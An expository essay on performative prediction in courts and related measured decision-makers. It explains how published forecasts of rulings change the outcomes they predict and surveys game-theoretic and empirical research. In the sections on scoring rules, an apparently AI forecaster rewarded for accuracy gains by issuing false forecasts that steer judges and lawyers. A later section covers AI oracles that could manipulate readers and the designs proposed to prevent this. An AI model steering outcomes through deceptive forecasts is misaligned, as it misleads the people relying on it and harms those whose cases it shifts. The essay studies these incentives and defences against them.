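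According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors think social reactions are so rarely continuous that the theorem hardly ever applies. That seems too pessimistic for large groups. If a hundred clinics used a hundred different cut-offs, each jump would be small and R would be nearly smooth. Prices and elections also combine the reactions of many people. A forecast about one judge is a harder case, because one reader with one cut-off can produce a large jump. The theorem also does not extend easily to more complicated settings. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

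There can also be a self-consistent forecast that no one can find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose a judge who would otherwise grant 40 per cent of claims sees a forecast above the court's average of 30 per cent, and raises their own rate by half the difference. The self-consistent forecast is then 50 per cent. If the judge trusts forecasts less and raises their rate by only a quarter of the difference, it is about 43 per cent.

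At the extreme, a judge might always do what the forecast says, so that R(f) = f and every forecast comes true. Palacio-Vera finds something similar in groups whose members all do what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. If such a group fully believes a public forecast, the forecast can come true even where nobody could have made a correct private forecast. The public forecast's accuracy is then no evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the group.

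Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can handle even discontinuous reactions by randomising. In the clinic's case, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 for each applicant. Those given 0.49 would get a lawyer and win 70 per cent of the time, while those given 0.51 would win 30 per cent of the time. Overall, applicants would be given forecasts of about one half and win about half the time, so the forecasts would be calibrated in a loose sense. Perdomo's method learns from past cases, so the forecaster doesn't need to know R in advance, but halving the error takes roughly four times as many cases.

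These forecasts would be useless to the clinic, because everyone would get a figure near 0.5 and the coin would decide who got a lawyer. Anyone who checked the 0.49s and the 0.51s separately would find both wrong by 21 percentage points. Perdomo makes a similar criticism and shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

### What happens when the forecaster keeps updating

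A company that doesn't know R can publish a forecast, measure the grant rate that follows and publish that rate as its next forecast. Engineers call this retraining, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it settles down. In their notation, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in a predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using that model, and ℓ for the loss, a penalty for prediction errors. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

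PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with cases Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data it has produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easier to check because a forecaster can test for it with the data at hand, while confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under all the others.

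In the judge's case the model is just the number f. If the loss is the squared difference between f and the outcome y, which is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal, then a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

The table shows the effect of retraining, starting from a forecast of 0.30. The first judge moves halfway towards the forecast, as before. Without a forecast, the second judge would also grant 40 per cent of claims, but she resents forecasts and moves away from them by one and a half times the gap between the forecast and 40 per cent. Her response is therefore R(f) = 1.0 − 1.5f, or 0 where that would be negative. The last column shows the clinic with the cut-off.

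| | Judge who moves towards the forecast | Judge who moves away from it | Clinic with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True rate after it, used as second forecast | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| True rate after second forecast | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.30 |
| True rate after third forecast | 0.388 | 0.738 | 0.70 |
| True rate after fourth forecast | 0.394 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first judge's rate approaches 0.40. The second judge also has a self-consistent forecast of 0.40, but each retraining moves the forecast further from 0.40, until the forecast alternates between 0 and 1. For the clinic, the forecasts alternate between 0.30 and 0.70 forever.

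Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem separates the first case from the other two using three quantities. The first, the sensitivity ε, is the most that the distribution of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The second, γ, is the loss's minimum upward curvature, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply away from the best model. The third, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

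For squared loss, the slope with respect to f is 2(f − y). It changes by 2 for each unit of change in f or y, so γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. Here ε is the steepness of R. It is 0.5 for the first judge, so the error halves every round. It is 1.5 for the second judge and infinite at the clinic's jump, both above the limit. Above the limit, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, though retraining might still converge in some cases.

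Even the first judge would be harder to forecast in practice. The table assumes that the forecaster measures the true rate exactly, but a judge who decides 100 claims at a true rate of 35 per cent could easily grant 30 or 40 of them by chance. An error of that size would hide the corrections in the table. The basic framework also assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that people react to each model as if it were the first. A judge who had watched the forecasts swing from 0.30 to 0.55 to 0.175 would probably stop taking them seriously, which would change R.

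De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object to searching for an equilibrium at all. In their example, a prosecutor's office uses scores to rank its cases, and the ranking changes those cases by affecting which witnesses the staff interview and what evidence they analyse. They think an institution should keep examining what its model does and judge the model by its effects. That is good advice for a court, where judges, laws and applicants all change. But the court would still need to know whether a published forecast had been right, and self-consistency is a reasonable standard for that.

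### How a reward for accuracy can change the rulings

Suppose a court pays its forecaster for accuracy. It would probably use a proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, which rewards honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If a judge ignores forecasts and grants 40 per cent of claims, a forecast of 0.40 has an average loss of 0.24, and every other forecast has a higher loss.

This no longer holds when the judge reads the forecast. The average loss is the sum of R(f) × (1 − R(f)), which measures how unpredictable the individual rulings are, and the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate. For the judge who moves halfway towards the forecast, these two parts add up as follows:

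| Forecast | True grant rate | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The forecaster does best by announcing 0, a false forecast that lowers the judge's grant rate from 40 to 20 per cent. Out of every 100 applicants, 20 lose claims they would otherwise have won. The judge's rulings become easier to predict, which raises the forecaster's score by more than the error lowers it. A company could arrive at the same result without intending to, by trying several forecasting models and keeping the one with the best record after publication.

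Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem is general. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no effect. For every such rule, there are mild reaction functions with exactly one self-consistent forecast under which some other forecast scores better. If a smooth reaction function were drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast would almost never be self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

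A small move away from 0.40 shows why. If the forecaster announces 0.38, the true rate falls to 0.39. The forecast is wrong by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the loss, but the rulings become more predictable, which subtracts 0.0021. The rule squares the error, so a small error adds very little to the loss, while the gain from shifting the outcome is roughly proportional to the shift. The main exception is a judge whose self-consistent rate is exactly one half, because a small shift from there barely affects predictability.

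A different scoring rule would change the size of the distortion. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 if the judge grants even one claim. Under this score, the forecaster would announce about 0.18 and the judge would grant about 29 per cent of claims. That is closer to 40 per cent, but the forecast is still wrong and still changes the rulings.

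Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the error of the best-scoring forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes under squared loss, the error is at most half the steepness of R, so a steepness of 0.1 allows an error of up to five percentage points. In their simulations of 948 random linear reactions with five possible outcomes, the distance between the announced and true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10. Real forecasts of judges may not be as distorted, because the distortion depends on how strongly judges and parties react, which cannot be determined by simulation.

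Testing forecasts on past rulings would not reveal this incentive. On the rulings that follow a forecast of 0.40, a forecast of 0 would perform badly, with an average loss of 0.40. Its loss falls to 0.20 only when it is published, because publishing it changes the rulings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the existing data "learning" and changing the data "steering". A forecaster can lower performative risk by doing either.

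With a stronger reaction, the self-consistent forecast can have the worst score. If R(f) = 0.10 + 0.8f, retraining settles at 0.50, where the average loss is 0.25, higher than for any other forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 reduces the loss to 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can have the highest performative risk. In its example, this happens once ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. For the judge, that threshold is a steepness of 0.5. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would score equally well by announcing 0, after which the judge grants 10 per cent of claims, or 1, after which the judge grants 90 per cent.

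The problem is smaller if people hardly react to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are then close together. For yes-or-no outcomes under squared loss, their theorem implies that the two forecasts differ by at most ε, the steepness of people's response. If ε is 0.02, the gap is at most two percentage points.

### Removing the reason to steer

One remedy is to adjust the forecast as if it had not affected the outcome. When a forecast of 0.30 produces a rate of 0.35, this method moves the next forecast up towards 0.35. A method that took the judge's reaction into account would move it down, because the average loss is lowest at a forecast of 0. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies the first method. A stop-gradient is a programming instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when working out how to adjust a model. The method leads to a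 self-consistent forecast, meaning one that matches the rate it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also get close to a self-consistent forecast, provided that each trader has little influence on the price.

The models discussed earlier learned from past Supreme Court rulings, which their predictions could not change, so their training did not reward influencing rulings. Such influence can be rewarded when someone adjusts or selects models by how accurate their forecasts are after publication.

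If several self-consistent forecasts exist, which one training reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Given how readers react, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent probabilities. Retraining from just below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and retraining from just above it leads to 0.9. Both forecasts are accurate and have the same squared loss, but the bank probably survives if the forecast is 0.1 and probably fails if it is 0.9.

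Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which forecast to publish. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a medical case in which a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The forecast looks correct in the records whether or not treatment would have saved the patient.

Another remedy is to design a better scoring rule. For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer wants, given a limit on the steepness of R. But these rules penalise errors very unevenly. A rule that keeps the error within one percentage point for the judge with a steepness of 0.5 would penalise a small misreport near two-thirds about 65 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. With a steepness of 1.5, the ratio would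 be about 270,000. A forecaster would have little reason to take care over probabilities near one half.

When a forecast covers three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. This matters for courts because many rulings have more than two possible results, as do the justices' votes in Katz and colleagues' model. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation, but a court would have to pay for the audits.

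It may be more practical for courts to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the grant rate that follows. Suppose the forecaster announces 0 and the judge then grants 20 of 100 claims. The squared gap is 0.04, and a correction for luck reduces it to about 0.038. A forecast of 0.40 would score 0 on average, the best possible result, so the forecaster would no longer gain by lowering the grant rate.

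This method needs at least two rulings that follow the same forecast, and many more to measure the gap precisely. It is better suited to forecasting a judge's yearly grant rate than the outcome of one unusual case. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the method cannot distinguish between them, because each has a gap of zero.

### Forecasting what follows from each response

The clinic's problem disappears if the forecaster publishes two numbers. The judge grants 70 per cent of claims when the applicant has a lawyer and 30 per cent otherwise, and both figures remain true whatever the clinic does. This is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome for each way someone might respond. Boeken and colleagues use a similar example, in which a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. Since no single forecast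 can be right in that situation, an accurate forecaster would give a separate one for each policy.

They prove that this works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. Suppose the clinic reads the forecasts but also interviews applicants and favours those whose stories it finds convincing. Some of the 70 per cent success rate would then come from the stories. If lower forecasts led the clinic to take on less convincing applicants, the success rate of those with lawyers would fall, so the forecast would still have changed its own accuracy.

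Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, rewarding accuracy may not produce it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier research, which can be applied to a lawyer choosing between two arguments. The first has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the second 25 per cent. If the forecaster is honest, the lawyer uses the first argument, and the forecaster's average squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first argument a 20 per cent chance, the lawyer uses the second, and the loss falls to about 0.19. The lie halves the client's chance of winning, but the forecaster's record doesn't reveal it because nobody tries the first argument.

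Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of misreporting for every way a reader might respond. In the lawyer's case, the client could pay the forecaster if the case is won, which removes the reason to recommend the weaker argument. The forecast could still be inaccurate, because a forecast of 90 per cent for the first argument would lead to the same choice. The client could add a bonus for accuracy, but it would have to be smaller than the difference in value between the two arguments, or the forecaster might again prefer the argument that is easier to predict.

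A court that wanted forecasts of its own judges could not easily copy this arrangement. A client knows whether they won, but a court has no similar measure of whether a judge ruled correctly. If the court paid the forecaster for grants or for refusals, the forecaster would have a reason to push judges toward that outcome.

The reader could also choose at random some of the time, so that every part of the forecast gets tested. A lawyer might do this with two arguments that seem about equally good, but a judge can't decide claims at random to check a forecast.

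### When the reader also decides the outcome

The clinic's conditional forecast works because the clinic reads it and the judge does not. If the judge reads a forecast, the judge's response is the ruling itself, so a forecast conditional on that response would reduce to the statement that a claim succeeds if the judge grants it.

The forecaster could condition on an earlier step, such as whether the judge holds a further hearing. The judge might read that 60 per cent of similar claims succeed after a further hearing and 30 per cent without one. These figures allow for the judge's choice about the hearing, but the judge may still remember the 60 per cent when writing the ruling and take it as a hint about what to decide. Boeken and colleagues' condition then fails, because the forecast can affect the ruling without affecting whether there is a hearing. Each figure now has its own reaction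 function, which might be steep, or might jump and have no self-consistent forecast.

The Kenyan reports had a milder version of this problem when they forecast how far clearance rates would rise if courts stopped missing their own hearings. Judges decided both whether to sit and how hard to work when they did. If a report made them work faster in general, the clearance rate could rise by more than the forecast even if the estimate for missed hearings was right.

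Conditioning a forecast on the response to it is more useful when the response is the judge's ruling and somebody else decides the outcome. For example, a trial judge could read two forecasts of the chance that an appeal court would overturn the ruling, one for if the judge grants a request and one for if the judge refuses it. For these forecasts to stay accurate, the appeal judges would have to be unaware of them, and the trial judge would have to give the same reasons as without them. A judge warned of a likely reversal might avoid it by writing a more careful ruling.

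A court could also keep the forecast from the judge and give it to an official who schedules hearings. The official could use it to decide which cases need more time, and the judge would see only that some hearings were longer. This comes close to the condition in the theorem, though a judge who noticed that doubtful cases got longer hearings could work out part of the forecast. Withholding the forecast would also defeat the main purpose of Chen's proposals, which is to show judges how they are likely to rule.

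### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't change a ruling if nobody sees it before the ruling is made. Armstrong and O'Rourke build on this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They define an oracle as an AI system that can only answer questions, and they worry that a powerful one would use its answers to manipulate people. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that part of the system occasionally hides an answer from the users, which gives the oracle a reason to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

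A court could seal the forecasts for a random tenth of its cases until after the rulings, and reward the forecaster only for accuracy in those cases. The forecaster would then get no direct reward from steering the judge in the other cases. The sealed cases would also help the court measure how people react to forecasts. If the judge granted 40 per cent of claims with sealed forecasts and 30 per cent of similar claims with open ones, the open forecasts would probably be lowering the grant rate.

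An open forecast may be wrong, however, because it predicts what the judge would do if nobody read it. For the judge who moves halfway towards forecasts, the sealed answer is 0.40, and it stays accurate when published because the judge still grants 40 per cent of claims. The judge who compares forecasts with the court's 30 per cent average would also grant 40 per cent without a forecast, but would grant 45 per cent after reading one of 0.40.

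Sometimes the error is useful. If the clinic would not send an applicant a lawyer without seeing a forecast, the counterfactual oracle gives that applicant a 30 per cent chance. The clinic sees this forecast and sends a lawyer, which raises the chance to 70 per cent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about warnings of future risks, which people usually hope will turn out wrong because someone acted on them.

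Sealing some forecasts works less well when the judge sees others every week. A judge who has read nine forecasts of refusal can guess the tenth, and may already have become stricter. A forecaster that planned ahead could use the open forecasts to make the judge more predictable in the sealed cases. To prevent this, the court would have to reward each forecast separately, in a way that gave the forecaster no incentive to influence later cases. Sealing would also slow the forecaster's learning, because only the sealed cases, a tenth of the total, would count.

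Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can send. This makes elaborate persuasion difficult, but a forecast of a ruling is already very short. To decide whether an applicant gets a lawyer, the clinic only needs to know whether the forecast is below 0.5.

### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) keeps the forecasts public and changes how forecasters are rewarded. Two or more forecasters predict the same thing in a zero-sum competition, where each gains only by being more accurate than the others. Making a case easier to predict helps all of them equally, so forecasters are no longer rewarded for it.

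In the earlier example of the lawyer with two arguments, suppose there are two forecasters and the lawyer uses whichever argument gets the highest rating from either. One forecaster honestly gives the first argument a 50 per cent chance and the other falsely gives it 20 per cent. The lawyer uses the first argument. The honest forecaster's average loss is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so lying raises the second forecaster's average loss by 0.09. If the second forecaster had been the only one, the lawyer would not have used the first argument, and the false forecast would not have been tested.

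Competition between forecasters can also remove the reward for steering a judge. Suppose the judge who moves halfway towards forecasts responds to the average of two forecasters' announcements. If both announce 0, the true rate is 20 per cent and they tie. A forecaster who switches to 0.10 raises the true rate to 22.5 per cent and scores 0.035 better than the rival. Each has a reason to move towards the true rate, and once both announce 0.40, neither can gain by moving away.

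Hudson proves that only zero-sum competition makes honest conditional forecasts possible when the decision-maker simply takes the best action. In small experiments, models trained with zero-sum competition did not learn to steer, even in settings that rewarded steering. Models that had already learned to steer unlearned it faster and more completely with this training than when the experimenters only removed the reward for steering.

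The experiments used a toy environment, and real forecasters care about more than their score. A company that sells forecasts to insurers might earn more by discouraging claims than it would lose by being less accurate than a rival. Competition also can't produce a correct single forecast for the clinic, since none exists. And if two systems learn from the same incomplete court records, they may make the same mistake about a judge. That mistake would worsen both scores equally, so comparing them would not reveal it.

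## Whether measured decision-makers improve or play to the measure

The judge who moves halfway towards a forecast and the judge who moves away from it are made-up examples. Apparently nobody has run the experiment, so we don't know how real judges would react. Researchers have studied the related question of how officials respond when someone counts their past decisions and reports the count. Some officials work better, while others play to the measure, which means they improve the recorded number without improving the work, or while making it worse.

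To tell whether decision-makers are improving or playing to the measure, a study needs evidence of quality besides the measure. That evidence is usually thin for judges, since experienced lawyers can disagree about the right ruling. Sports officials are a useful comparison because their mistakes are easier to identify.

### A public list of late motions

Since 1990, US law has required the federal courts' administrative office to report twice a year which motions each judge has left undecided for more than six months and which cases have been pending for more than three years. The report names the judges but carries no penalty, and federal judges have life tenure and protected salaries. Even so, one judge called it a "report of shame", according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

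De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, used the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and found that judges closed many more cases in the week before each list. They also hand-coded almost 800 motions for summary judgment (requests that a judge decide a case without a trial) filed on either side of a cut-off in August and September 2011. To stay off the list, a judge had about seven months to decide a motion filed on 29 August but about thirteen months for one filed two days later.

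The list cut the average time to decide a motion by 10 to 30 days but delayed some motions. According to Jotwell's review of a 2018 draft, the delays occurred because judges who had missed one deadline had little reason to hurry until the next, and about a fifth of the overdue motions were not decided until roughly three weeks before it. The three-year rule for whole cases had no effect on speed, probably because judges finish most cases within three years anyway.

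The draft also reported that appeal courts were 40 per cent more likely to send back cases closed in list weeks. Careless rulings may not be the reason. Judges choose which cases to leave until the last week, and difficult cases are more likely both to be late and to be decided wrongly, so these cases might have come back more often even without the list. The published article is more cautious and calls its evidence of extra errors "suggestive".

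*Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (Petkun, 2026) largely avoids this problem by comparing motions by filing date, which judges do not control. Motions filed just before and just after a cut-off should be alike except for how long the judge has before the list appears. An appendix to an earlier version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), reports that among about 90,000 motions filed within six weeks of a cut-off, judges with six extra months took about 0.8 months longer to decide. The average was 5.4 months.

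That is a difference of about 14 per cent between the motions most and least exposed to the list. Petkun estimates that the list saves only about 4 per cent of the time spent on motions overall. He got this figure by drawing a smooth curve of how long motions would take if the deadline had no effect, then measuring how many decisions had moved from just after the deadline to just before it. Delays later in the case cancelled out part of the saving.

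The extra time did not noticeably change how often judges granted motions or how often the losing side appealed. But when the losing side did appeal, the appeal court upheld the decision about four percentage points more often if the judge had been given longer to make it. The list therefore seems to have made some rulings worse without favouring either side. The 2018 draft found that rulings made near the deadline favoured defendants more often, but that comparison, too, depended on which cases judges left until the end.

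The effect on appeals is less certain than the effect on speed. It is clear when the comparison includes motions filed up to three or more weeks from the cut-off, but it disappears when only those filed within one week are compared, which leaves fewer cases. Motions filed before and after the cut-off also differed slightly before any judge acted. For example, prisoners' cases were two percentage points less common after the cut-off.

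### Why faster work can be worse work

An earlier appendix to the same research, *Nudges for Judges* (2021), uses a model to explain the problem. In the model, a judge divides effort between speed and procedural fairness, but the list shows speed and not fairness. If putting more effort into one makes it harder to put effort into the other, a stronger incentive for speed reduces fairness.

A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Let s be the judge's effort on speed and f the effort on fairness. The judge gains b for each unit of s, by staying off the list, and 1 for each unit of f, out of professional pride. The cost of the effort is (s² + f²)/2 + ksf, where k measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. As long as neither effort falls to zero, the judge does best with:

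s = (b − k)/(1 − k²) and f = (1 − kb)/(1 − k²)

If k is 0.5 and b is 1, the judge puts 0.67 units of effort into speed and the same into fairness. If the list becomes more embarrassing and b rises to 1.5, effort on speed doubles to 1.33 and effort on fairness halves to 0.33. If k is 0, effort on fairness stays the same however strong the incentive for speed. For example, a judge whose finished draft has been sitting on a desk for weeks can issue it sooner without taking effort away from other work.

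The appendix also discusses judges who procrastinate. A judge who keeps putting off a motion may welcome a deadline, and some of the time saved then harms no one. But appeal courts upheld the hurried decisions at a lower rate, which suggests that the list did more than end procrastination.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* (Ash and MacLeod, 2014) provides further evidence that judges need time to do good work. When judges on American state supreme courts were under less time pressure, they wrote better-researched opinions, which later judges cited more often. Citations show that an opinion was useful to other judges, not that it was correct. But these judges weren't paid to be cited, so they apparently used the extra time to do better work for its own sake.

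### Quotas that affect careers

Many countries go further than naming slow judges, and Chen and Nagarathinam list several examples in *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*. Spain used to tie part of judges' pay to their workload, but the country's Supreme Court ended this because it endangered their independence. The US Department of Justice has set immigration judges a target of 700 completed cases a year. China's evaluation system, in force since 2011, ties bonuses, promotion and demotion to targets for closing cases and for reversals on appeal.

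A judge can also play to a reversal target, even though such a target seems like a remedy for careless work. The judge could informally ask the appeal court how it would decide a case and then rule the same way. The reversal rate would fall, but the losing party's appeal would go to judges who had already said how they would decide it.

Chen and Nagarathinam studied Croatia, where judges earn a set number of points for each type of case. A municipal civil judge must earn the equivalent of about 165 standard cases a year, and court presidents check progress every month. Judges who repeatedly earn less than 80 per cent of the target can lose their jobs, while those who exceed the target improve their chances of promotion.

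The data cover about four million civil and commercial cases decided from 2010 to 2016. On the second-to-last day of the month, courts closed about 60 per cent more cases than the daily average, and on the last day they closed about twice the average. Judges also took less time to decide cases after the final hearing. The losing side appealed against about 4.7 per cent of decisions made in the last ten days of the month, compared with 4.3 per cent of earlier ones.

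That is four extra appeals per thousand decisions, so most of the hurried rulings led to no extra appeal. An appeal also doesn't show that the ruling was wrong. Chen and Nagarathinam argue that judges padding their totals would choose easy cases, which people appeal less often, so the true effect of haste could be larger. This is plausible, but their data do not show how difficult each case was.

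Chen and Nagarathinam also report that firms sued in these cases earned about a third less profit after a month-end ruling than after an earlier one. A few days' haste seems unlikely to reduce profits that much. Another possible explanation is that judges issue more full judgments at the end of the month, while settlements are spread more evenly, and a firm that loses a judgment has to pay. The controls the paper describes include the size and type of the claim but not whether the case ended in a judgment or a settlement.

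Croatia's evaluators also score judges on how often appeal courts uphold their decisions, yet the end-of-month rush continued. One likely reason is that a closed case counts towards this month's total, while a reversal may come much later and affects a rate averaged over several years.

### Private figures for court managers

*Information Frictions and Court Performance* (Carrillo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a gentler form of measurement in Chile. It involved the managers of 49 family courts, who schedule hearings and supervise staff but do not decide cases. The managers could already see their court's performance figures in an online system, but more than a third had not logged in during the 14 months to August 2019. Of those who answered a survey, 31 per cent were wrong by more than a quarter about their court's recent clearance rate.

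Carrillo and colleagues randomly divided the courts into groups. Some managers received a simpler dashboard, and others received the same dashboard with a comparison to a similar court. Some managers in each group also received emails encouraging them to use the system. Over the five-month trial, the simpler dashboard raised clearance rates by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate normally varies. The dashboard with the comparison worked less well. It highlighted each manager's best result and two worst, which may have drawn attention away from their other results.

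The managers saw these figures privately, but they face annual evaluations by their superiors, and court staff receive a bonus if the court meets its targets. The trial therefore tested whether clearer information helps people who already have an incentive to act on it.

Carrillo and colleagues found no loss of quality, but with so few courts they could detect only fairly large changes. At the start, the courts that later received the new dashboard held about 60 per cent of hearings as first scheduled, compared with 69 per cent in the other courts. The researchers adjusted for this difference.

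As in the Kenyan trial, the improvement was in administration. A better timetable can shorten a case without changing how long the judge spends on it, which corresponds to k close to 0 in the model above. A similar dashboard that showed judges how often they granted custody to fathers would be a very different experiment, because it would measure their rulings.

### Sentencing before an election

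Washington State voters elect trial judges every four years, so a judge who displeases them can lose the job. *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2012) examines whether sentences changed as elections approached. Its data include 276,119 cases and 265 judges from July 1995 to December 2006, and the analysis focuses on the 18,447 cases of murder, rape, robbery and assault.

Sentences for these crimes were about 10 per cent longer at the end of a judge's election cycle than at the beginning, which adds six or seven months in prison to the average sentence of 67 months. Judges could exceed the range in the state's sentencing guidelines if they gave reasons, and they did so about 50 per cent more often by the end of the cycle.

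Several comparisons point to elections as the cause. Judges about to retire did not become harsher. Sentences for less serious crimes did not follow the election cycle, and neither did sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges face election at other times. The increase also ended when the judges' own election cycle ended, not when other officials' cycles did.

The judges were probably responding to publicity about individual cases rather than to a published average. Berdejó and Yuchtman found 4,603 newspaper stories that involved both Superior Court judges and sentencing, and about 80 per cent of them mentioned a violent crime. The pressure fell on the cases that voters were most likely to notice, because a judge could expect a lenient sentence for robbery to appear in the newspaper or a rival's advertisement, while hardly anyone would hear about a minor theft.

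Two people who committed the same robbery received different sentences because one was sentenced closer to election day. This is unfair whichever sentence was correct, so the study can identify playing to the measure even though nobody knows the right sentence. Supporters of elections might call the longer sentences accountability, since about 83 per cent of Americans in a long-running survey thought their local courts were not harsh enough. But if longer sentences were right, judges should have imposed them throughout the term.

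Washington is unusual in having election cycles in sentencing. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected more than three million sentencing decisions from ten states. They found these cycles in Washington, Pennsylvania and North Carolina, which earlier researchers had studied, but no clear evidence of them in the other six states that elect judges. They suspect that researchers started with the states where data were easiest to get, and that voters there may have demanded the data because they already suspected such cycles.

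The cycles were strongest where elections were most competitive. In Washington, 32 per cent of judicial elections had more than one candidate, compared with 38 per cent in North Carolina and 10 per cent in Minnesota. This suggests that judges respond more to the risk of losing their jobs than to elections themselves. With only ten states, though, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Dippel and Poyker's interviews with judges and lawyers suggested that professional norms may discourage lawyers from challenging a sitting judge.

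Elections may also take up judges' time. Ash and MacLeod found that the quality of state supreme court judges' work fell when they were up for election, which they attribute to campaigning. Harvey and Yntiso (2021), in *Judicial Accountability and Racial Disparity in Criminal Appeals*, warn that elected and appointed judges may receive different cases, which is a problem for simpler comparisons between the two groups. Following the same judges through an election cycle reduces this problem.

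### Basketball referees after bad publicity

In May 2007 the New York Times ran a front-page story on a study of racial bias among professional basketball referees. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that players were called for more fouls when all three referees were of a different race from them than when all three shared their race. Television and radio also covered the study, and LeBron James and Kobe Bryant commented on it.

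Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then compared the four seasons before the publicity with the four after it. The referees' race should not affect how many fouls a player receives, so they could look for bias without knowing whether any particular call was right. They controlled for the player, the referees and whether the player was at home. The table shows the difference in fouls per 48 minutes, the length of a game. A typical player received about 4.4 fouls per 48 minutes.

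| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls from referees of another race | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.18 | ±0.12 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.23 | ±0.18 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | 0.00 | ±0.17 |

The bias seems to have vanished, but the estimates are imprecise. The fall from 0.23 to zero has a margin of error of 0.25, so it could be due to chance. The later seasons are also consistent with a remaining bias of 0.17, almost as large as in the original study.

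Pope and colleagues looked for an explanation for the bias's apparent disappearance. Of 66 regular referees, 55 continued after 2007, and those who left had been no more biased than the rest. The share of games with racially mixed crews stayed close to 73 per cent. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The researchers concluded that referees had probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

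Other explanations remain possible. The version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* published in 2018 adds that players might have adapted or the league might have pressured referees. A betting scandal also brought every referee under closer scrutiny in July 2007, two months after the publicity, when news broke that the FBI was investigating the referee Tim Donaghy. According to Time, the league disputed the original finding of bias.

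The news coverage was about referees as a group, so no referee had a personal score to improve. Pope and colleagues ask whether telling the referees privately would have worked as well. They cannot tell from their data, because every referee was exposed to the same publicity at the same time.

### Baseball umpires under cameras

Cameras can check a baseball umpire more directly. If the batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. In the mid-2000s, some ballparks had a camera system called QuesTec that recorded where the ball went. The league could compare the umpire's calls with the recording, but umpires' scores were not published.

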